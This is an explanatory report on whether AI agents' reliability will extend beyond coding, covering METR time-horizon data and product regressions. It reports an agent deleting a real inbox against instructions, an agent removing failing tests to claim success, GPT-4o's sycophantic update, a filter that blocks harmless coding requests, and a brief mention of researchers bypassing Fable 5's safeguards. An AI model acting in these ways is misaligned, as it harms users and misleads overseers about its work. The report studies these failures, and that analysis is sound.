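# Will Steady Gains in AI Agents Extend Reliable Use from Narrow Domains to Broader Tasks?

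## The claim and the terms it depends on

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using software tools and reacting to what the tools return. Two widely used examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, mainly write and repair computer programs. Many people who build or use such agents expect them to spread far beyond programming. They argue, roughly, that agents keep improving, as software does, so today's versions are the weakest anyone will ever use, and the dependable work that agents now do in a few fields will in time extend to most work. This argument has at least four separate premises, and people use its key words ("reliable", "narrow", "broader") in quite different senses.

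### How an agent does a job

Suppose a programmer types "fix the bug in the auth module", an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. The auth module is the part of a program that handles logging in. Ordinary software around the model first builds a prompt, the whole text that the model will receive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, the prompt combines general rules, project rules, the user's request, the conversation so far, any tool results and often a description of the available tools.

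The model takes in the prompt and returns a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that requests an action, here opening a certain file. The model cannot open the file itself, so the surrounding software checks that the request falls within the agent's permissions, opens the file, adds its contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model might then return a request to run the program's tests, which are small pieces of code that check whether the rest behaves as intended. If two tests fail, the software adds the failure messages to the prompt, and the model proposes an edit. The software runs the tests again, and if an automatic style checker flags a line, the model corrects it and the tests run once more. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call, and the programmer reads a report of what changed.

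This looping separates an agent from a script. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an early 2026 essay by a programmer with several decades of experience, illustrates the difference with the task of booking a flight to New York. A script with a fixed list of steps works until the airline changes its booking procedure, and then it gets stuck or buys the wrong ticket. The essay counts a system as an agent only to the extent that it can keep pursuing the goal when something unexpected happens. Agency is therefore a matter of degree, and the essay adds that people often call systems agents when they only follow scripts.

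Developers call the surrounding software the harness. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the Codex harness as the part that provides "the core agent loop and execution logic". The harness runs the commands, enforces the permissions and keeps the records. Keeping records is hard because the prompt grows with every tool call and a model can take in only so much text at once. On a long job the harness has to summarise the earlier steps, and details can get lost. Developers can swap the model or the harness without changing the other. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that the Codex harness can run with models other than OpenAI's, provided they fit a common interface.

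### Two ways to improve an agent

An agent gets better when its maker releases a new model or when someone improves the harness. Second Thoughts describes a model as a single data file of trillions of numbers whose individual meaning nobody knows. Even a small update to a model is a big project, and releases come months apart. The harness is traditional software and can change much faster. Its developers can reword an instruction or add a connection to another program in an afternoon, and Claude Code sometimes has several releases in one day.

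A typical harness improvement deals with forgetting. Agents start each working session with no memory of the last one, so in later sessions they sometimes declared a half-finished job complete. According to The Decoder, Anthropic addressed this by having a first agent set up a progress file that later agents read and update. The model did not change. For a model improvement, the essayist at Second Thoughts points to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Earlier coding agents were useful but made plenty of mistakes, and getting dependable work from them took expertise. After the release, the essayist could build software without looking at the code.

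So the comparison with software is literally true of the harness but only loosely true of the model. When Codex users reported bugs in how the harness managed its prompts, OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty part and change it. A model is a file of trillions of numbers, with no single line that makes it declare success too early. To correct that behavior, developers have to train the model further and then check what else changed.

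### Capability, reliability and reliable use

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and researchers usually measure it as the average success rate on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently the agent succeeds, including under small changes in the task, and how predictable and limited in harm its failures are. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had let an agent manage a test inbox for weeks without trouble, which showed that it was capable of the task. When Yue pointed it at a real inbox, the agent lost the original instruction and deleted everything, although it had been told to pause and ask for confirmation first. The change of inbox looks trivial to a person, but the agent failed without warning, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

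People have reliable use of an agent when they give it real work and still benefit after accounting for the checking and the errors. Measured in time, instructing the agent, checking its output and fixing its mistakes must together take less time than doing the job by hand. The essayist at Second Thoughts once spent half an hour writing detailed instructions for a piece of code that would have taken a day or more to write. The agent got all of it right on the first try, and the essayist felt confident enough to skip the review. But checking can also take longer than doing the work. Someone can fill a spreadsheet of 1,000 cells in a few minutes with repeating formulas, while anyone else who wants to be sure it is right may need far longer to go through the cells.

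The cost of checking also falls least as agents improve. Christian Catalini of the MIT Sloan School of Management found that AI can now produce complex work at close to no cost, while biology fixes the time a person needs to check it (summarised in MIT Sloan, 2026).

An agent can be reliable enough to use without being perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on how much harm an error does. The Decoder notes that an agent that fails one time in ten is useless for critical processes. The same failure rate might be tolerable in the app that the Second Thoughts essayist built to summarise newsletters and podcasts. The app saves an hour a day by showing which ones deserve a full read, and a bad summary means missing one episode.

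### Narrow domains, broader tasks and how training connects them

A narrow domain is a field of similar tasks with clear instructions and a settled standard of success. One example is renaming a function throughout a program, which is among the repetitive, well-defined jobs that OpenAI's engineers give to Codex, according to ByteByteGo. A broader task mixes several skills, depends on scattered or unstated information, or has no settled standard of success. For example, a client of Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant whom Goldman interviewed, wanted to automate all communication with investors. The AI drafted the emails very well but could not tell when a funder was losing interest and needed a different approach, and nobody could have written instructions for that in advance.

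Most narrow domains have a clear standard because their tasks are checkable, meaning that a person or, better, a program can judge the result quickly, cheaply and accurately. A bug is checkable if a test fails before the repair and passes after it. Skilled users deliberately create such checks. Jesse Vincent, for example, has a tool for teaching an agent new skills. It first confirms that the agent cannot do a sample task without the skill, then installs the skill and tries the task again. A slide deck is much less checkable. The journalist Jessica Lessin had Claude Code prepare slides on a trip to Davos and found them mostly accurate and competently made but useless to anyone who followed technology closely, which only such a reader could judge.

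Checkable tasks also make good training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. For programming, a computer can do the scoring by running tests on each attempt. Where no test exists, developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. That signal is weaker, and Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025) blames it for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already believe, because people tend to pick such answers.

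Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. If a model trained only on programming problems became better at finding gaps in a legal contract, that would be transfer. If its developers had also trained it on thousands of contracts, the improvement might be as useful, but it would be little evidence that the model would improve in fields it hadn't been trained on. Outsiders have trouble distinguishing the two cases because companies train their models on so many things. The Second Thoughts essayist thinks that AI systems partly make up for shallow understanding with training on an enormous range of specific tasks. On that view, agents could still learn to do most kinds of work, but one field at a time, because someone would have to build the training tasks for each.

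### Is coding a narrow domain?

Coding includes work that looks narrow, such as "fix this bug", and work that looks broad, such as "look after this program". This complicates the argument that reliable use will spread from narrow domains to broader tasks, because people who make it usually treat coding as the narrow domain and everything else as broader.

Fixing a bug is a narrow task only when the tests cover what the user cares about and the agent has to leave them unchanged. The Second Thoughts essayist told an agent that one element of a website looked wrong when a phone was in dark mode, which shows light text on a dark background. The agent tried to stop every part of the page from going dark instead of repairing that element. This dealt with the complaint in a sense, but any web designer would have known it was the wrong repair. On other occasions, the essayist asked an agent to change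 some code and make sure that all the tests passed. It worked for ten minutes and reported success, but its output mentioned that seven tests did not suit the new code and that it would just remove them. The standard was explicit and a program could check it, but the agent met it by removing part of it.

The task "look after this program" has no defined end. Someone has to decide which complaints deserve attention, whether to replace an ageing component now or next year, and when to refuse a feature users want. It may take months to find out whether those decisions were good. Yet most of the hours would go on jobs of the first kind, and an agent that did those well would already be useful.

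The distinction between narrow and broad is therefore one of degree, and a single field can contain both kinds of task. We learn more about a task from how much of the standard for judging it is written down than from the profession it belongs to. Reliable use can spread sideways, from checkable work in programming to checkable work in accounting, for example, or upwards, from fixing bugs to running a software project. Success in one direction is weak evidence about the other. Calling a task narrow because agents do it well would make the argument true or false by definition.

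### Where the saying comes from

In *Co-Intelligence* (2024), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies innovation, wrote that whatever AI the reader had "is going to be the worst AI you will ever use". Mollick popularised the line, though someone else may have used it earlier. Close to that line, Mollick also forecast that the next phase of AI would bring more agents, able to plan a holiday with little human help.

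Mollick offered the saying as advice. In an interview with Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs, it is the last of Mollick's four rules for working with AI and begins with the word "assume". Mollick's point was that start-ups should stop building products around the weaknesses of current models, because those weaknesses would pass. Mollick was careful about the long run, saying in the interview that "We don't know how good AI is going to get", and the book's introduction expects progress to slow at some point. The interviewer, Darius Teter, was less careful and told listeners that today's AI "will be nothing compared to what's coming". Others also came to use the saying less carefully, and by September 2025 Prospect described it as what enthusiasts say after showing off a new product.

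Taken literally, the sentence rules out decline but doesn't specify how much or how quickly agents will improve. Every future agent could be better than the one that emptied Yue's inbox and still not be reliable enough to manage an inbox unsupervised.

### The argument in numbered premises

To get from that floor to the spread of reliable use takes three more premises. The full argument runs as follows.

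1. Capability rises steadily. Mollick defends this in One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, a newsletter post of June 2026 that speaks of "a steady doubling of capability" and cites, among other evidence, estimates of how many hours of human work an AI can do from a single prompt. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted it in 2025, suggesting that progress might follow an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels out.

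2. Later versions will not be worse. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, took this for granted in an April 2025 interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*, and drew the conclusion that companies should build for abilities that are only just emerging. Prospect disputes it, on the grounds that web search got worse while its technology improved, and that an owner can deliberately alter a model for the worse.

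3. Rising capability brings reliability. The Second Thoughts essayist gives this some support from experience, having found coding agents "considerably more robust" since late 2025. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer who spoke to Goldman in February 2026, warned that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 of them, though Anadkat too expected agents to need less supervision as methods of measurement improve.

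4. Gains in narrow domains carry over to broader tasks. Mollick again is a defender, writing in One Useful Thing's *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* that "what is happening in coding is going to be happening in many fields". Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the company AI21 Labs, told Goldman that deep automation is possible in highly structured fields such as coding and mathematics, but that for most business processes the work of making agents reliable often outweighs the benefit. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, made a related point about jobs, which consist largely of work that depends on context and relationships.

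Therefore reliable use will spread from narrow domains to most work.

The conclusion fails in a different way depending on which premise is false. If capability levels off, the spread of reliable use slows in every domain at once. If capability rises but reliability does not, agents will finish longer and longer jobs and people will still have to check each one, so Catalini's bottleneck gets worse. If the fourth premise is false, agents could become fully reliable at fixing bugs while Whitehead's client still writes to investors by hand. The second premise matters most to a business that has already built its work around an agent, because an update can break the task it depends on even if average performance rises across versions. Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish when reliable use will spread. A company deciding this year whether to hand over its bookkeeping needs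 to know how fast capability is rising and how much of that gain carries over to bookkeeping.

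## How steadily agent capability has risen

To check whether capability rises steadily, researchers need a scale that gives meaningful scores to models from both 2019 and 2026. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, rarely provides one for long, because early models fail almost every task and later models pass almost every one. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, addressed this problem by ranking tasks according to how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and the resulting chart is now the best-known evidence that capability rises steadily.

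### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds; one is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer). Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

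METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the human time for the 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

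Next, each agent attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline, one for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is a length estimated by the fit, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. So h is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, it was about 110 minutes. The length at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. If the ratio for o3 was five, the curve gives it an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task, 50% at 110 minutes and 20% at about nine hours.

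METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line fits the data well from GPT-2 (2019), which had a horizon of two seconds, to o3. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What the number means

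A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task in terms of how long it takes people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Much of the 50% success rate that defines a time horizon reflects which tasks an agent can do, rather than an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. They calculated that if repeated attempts at a task were independent,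 about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. A user therefore can't tell from a new task's length whether an agent can do it.

The human times also come from people who were new to the work. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

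### The trend up to November 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the chart, enlarging the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, METR's latest figure from the old tasks. But the revised chart shows a steeper recent trend. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured from 2024.

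When the same models were tested on the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions were 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones make the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 therefore depends on which tasks METR included.

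The new tasks were nearly too easy for the next models as well. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, explained why this interval was so wide in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model passes nearly everything, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

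*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, wrote that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 12 times the lower end, so "about a work week" is best read as a rough estimate.

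| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | recent models | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

### A second measure: the Epoch Capabilities Index

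The research group Epoch AI tracks progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score using a statistical technique also used to analyse exams. The technique estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, based on which models did well on which tests, so a good result counts for more on a test where most models do badly. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this design lets Epoch draw on many more benchmarks than METR, but a point on the index lacks the everyday meaning of METR's unit, an hour of human work.

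Two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, top the index, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). When Epoch tried them on real tasks from its own work, neither met the standard it sets for employees.

The index is useful here mainly as a check on METR's results. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, noted that progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, about when METR's horizons began to grow faster. The matching timing makes it less likely that the acceleration comes only from METR's choice of tasks. The two measures aren't fully independent, though, because they rank many of the same models, and AI companies put disproportionate effort into the coding skills METR tests.

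### How far the trend survives criticism

Most critics have found more wrong with the horizons of particular models than with the speed at which horizons grow. This is because only an error that affects long tasks differently from short ones can change the growth rate. If every human time in METR's set were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would stay the same.

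*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tested this on METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known and ignores the people who tried and failed. Taking those failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 hours or 92. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the real trend is steeper than the chart shows.

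The long tasks have another weakness, which could bias the trend either way. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the other 26. If those estimates were twice the true times, the horizon of a model that depends on them would be overstated by one doubling, equal to 3.6 months of progress at the recent pace. Statistical method also matters more for long tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

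Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem in the middle of the scale. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. The two statisticians instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally large on METR's chart. Their correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the period of GPT-4, and makes almost no difference for the strongest models.

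They don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports it. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and when they rescaled those scores to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The steady rise therefore appears in the ability scores as well as in hours. The conversion into hours is less well supported, and they warn against assuming it will hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, the most the set then covered, where difficulty might level off again or rise sharply.

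Even perfect measurement of METR's tasks would mainly cover work with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on tidy tasks, although METR's messiest tasks are still tidier than most jobs.

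The rate also varies within software. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real repairs to public software, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the time estimates for the easier repairs were too low. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats horizons as "benchmark-specific" summaries that depend on the type of task and the people who set the human times. METR has found exponential growth in other fields too, but from very different starting levels.

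### What forecasters got wrong

The critics have mostly examined past results, but a trend also has to predict future ones. Cotra's forecasts are a useful test because they were specific. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would stay below about 40. The seven-month trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher in case the recent acceleration was real. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called those forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed more than 100 hours.

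If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it was near the top of Cotra's January range before the year was over. It is also well short of the March guess, although stronger models have come out since and METR changed its tasks in between. So Cotra's January forecast was too low even though it allowed for some acceleration, and the March guess may have overcorrected after one striking result, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out at the time that the model's 80% horizon lay close to the existing trend, which suggested that noise had inflated the 50% figure.

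Forecasters have also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. Spending did increase, but no large jump in horizons followed. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, somewhat faster than before. This fits a steady trend better than a plateau or a sudden leap.

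### What another year would bring

A horizon of h hours that doubles every d months will be h × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. Starting from 40 hours, a year at the old seven-month doubling time gives 40 × 2^(12/7), or about 130 hours, a little over three working weeks. A year at 3.6 months gives 40 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 400 hours, which is ten working weeks. After two years, the figures are about 430 hours and 4,100 hours (roughly two working years).

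The disagreement about speed soon matters more than the disagreement about today's level. If the true starting point is 2.3 times lower than 40 hours, agents reach any given task length about four months later at the fast pace and about eight months later at the slow one. But task lengths at the fast pace would be three times those at the slow pace after one year, and nine times after two.

It is less clear what a horizon of 400 hours would mean. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Cotra observes that few month-long software projects would count as long tasks, since a team can usually divide them up. On an extreme version of that view, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the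 work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Agents' performance on real work may also fall far short of such extrapolations. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the extrapolations at 80% success were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data.

### What could change the pace

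Computing power is the most obvious limit. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that the computing power used in AI grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons grew on the old trend. The post predicts that this growth will slow after 2030, when continuing it would cost trillions of dollars.

Reinforcement learning could run into a limit sooner. A company can expand it cheaply while it takes up a small part of the training budget. If it accounts for 1% of the computing power, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, using ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. The post therefore predicted that doubling times would start to lengthen in 2026 or 2027 and return to about seven months. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no lengthening so far, since it is almost the same as the post's estimate of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025.

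AI could also speed up its own development. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using a model that METR assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold gain in speed. The pilot tested only one task, with an easily measured result.

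METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, citing the need to keep it from competitors.

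Citing these findings, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agreed that AI was closer to automating AI research than expected but was less sure that progress would keep accelerating. More capable models do more research, which produces more capable models, but experiments also require computing power, and a shortage of it could slow progress. A doubling of speed without a shortage rules out the strongest form of this worry, though a shortage could still come later.

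Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) thought it seemed a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. People still do part of the work that keeps the trend going, and they could speed up or slow down.

No theory requires horizons to double at a fixed rate. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates aren't used to calculate horizons, and that the straight line appears only when horizons are plotted against those dates. The data are also consistent with the S-curve that Gary Marcus suggested in 2025, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth. METR says that it has seen no slowdown, and that for the same reason a fitted S-curve would reveal almost nothing about where growth might level off. Since Marcus raised the possibility, the longest measured horizon has grown from a few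 hours to about a work week, so any ceiling for this kind of task is higher than that.

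## Whether today's agents are the weakest that will exist

The claim that later versions won't be worse can mean that the best agent available never gets worse, that the product a customer uses never gets worse, or that a newer version never does any task worse than an older one. The first is close to certain, but the other two are false. METR's chart follows the strongest models of each period, so it could keep rising while the agent a particular company uses gets worse. Mollick's phrase "the worst AI you will ever use" is about products, but the strongest argument for it is about the best agent available.

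### The best agent in existence

A trained model is a file, so its developer can keep a copy and go back to it if the next model turns out worse. Training another model can therefore raise the best available ability but can't lower it.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. A model is even less likely to disappear once its weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026, and no company or government can now recall every copy.

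But the public can't always use the best model that exists. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in cybersecurity and mathematics. Its weights also came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Even at half a byte each, the 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. So published weights guarantee the public a minimum level of capability, but that level is below the best model's, and running the model is expensive.

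The formula also assumes that each model's ability is fixed. But a preserved model's training data contains nothing about programming tools released later, and the model may fail on a website that has changed since it was trained. Its success rate on the same job can therefore fall even though the model itself hasn't changed. The best agent in existence would get worse in this way only if the world became harder for agents faster than developers improved them.

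### The product a customer uses

A single product name can cover several versions of a model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, several times under the same name, and the update of April 24 and 25, 2025 made it worse. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

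The results of OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update. It began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

Claude got worse in August and September 2025 because of faults in the systems that ran it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests from August 5 and, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests, so the quality of the same model depended partly on where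 a customer bought it. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

In March and April 2026, the faults were in Claude Code's harness. Developers can change a harness quickly, which also lets them break it quickly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

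- On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it released code that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
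- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) stressed that the models weren't to blame. These faults didn't affect customers who connected their own software directly to the models. Better models may help prevent some such faults. When Anthropic tested its code-review tool on the faulty changes, with the surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the forgetting bug, which Opus 4.6 missed.

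AI companies also withdraw models that still work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers after users protested. A business that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model may have to start again when that model is withdrawn, even if the replacement is better on average.

Government action can also take a model out of use. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Customers could still use the less powerful Opus 4.8, according to Fortune (2026). The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities,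 according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a stricter filter. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so for some ordinary programming the product was weaker than the one Anthropic had withdrawn 19 days earlier.

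Developers sometimes weaken a model on purpose. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on requests for help with advanced AI development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's safety document, which listed methods such as modifying the user's prompt and altering the model's internal processing. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, pointed out that a developer who got bad advice couldn't know whether the model had made a mistake or a hidden limit had applied. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic agreed to make them visible.

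Moonshot also gave up some capability on purpose, in its case to limit misuse. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights, and that it said it had reduced the model's hacking ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* still presents the model as the company's most capable open-weight model of its size, with major advances in coding.

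Most of the accidental declines were short. OpenAI undid its update within a week, and Anthropic's two sets of faults each lasted six or seven weeks. Someone comparing this year's agent with last year's might never notice them, but a company that runs an agent every day would, and a good yearly average can't make up for its bad month.

### Performance on a particular task

An agent can improve on average and still get worse at some tasks. Suppose an old version completes 70 of 100 tasks, and a new one completes 20 that the old one failed but fails 5 that the old one completed. The score rises from 70 to 85, but the new version is worse for anyone who depends on those 5 tasks. Such losses are hard to avoid because developers can't adjust one skill in isolation. Opus 4.7, for instance, wrote more than its predecessor, which helped it with hard problems. Anthropic then instructed it to be brief,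 and that hurt its coding.

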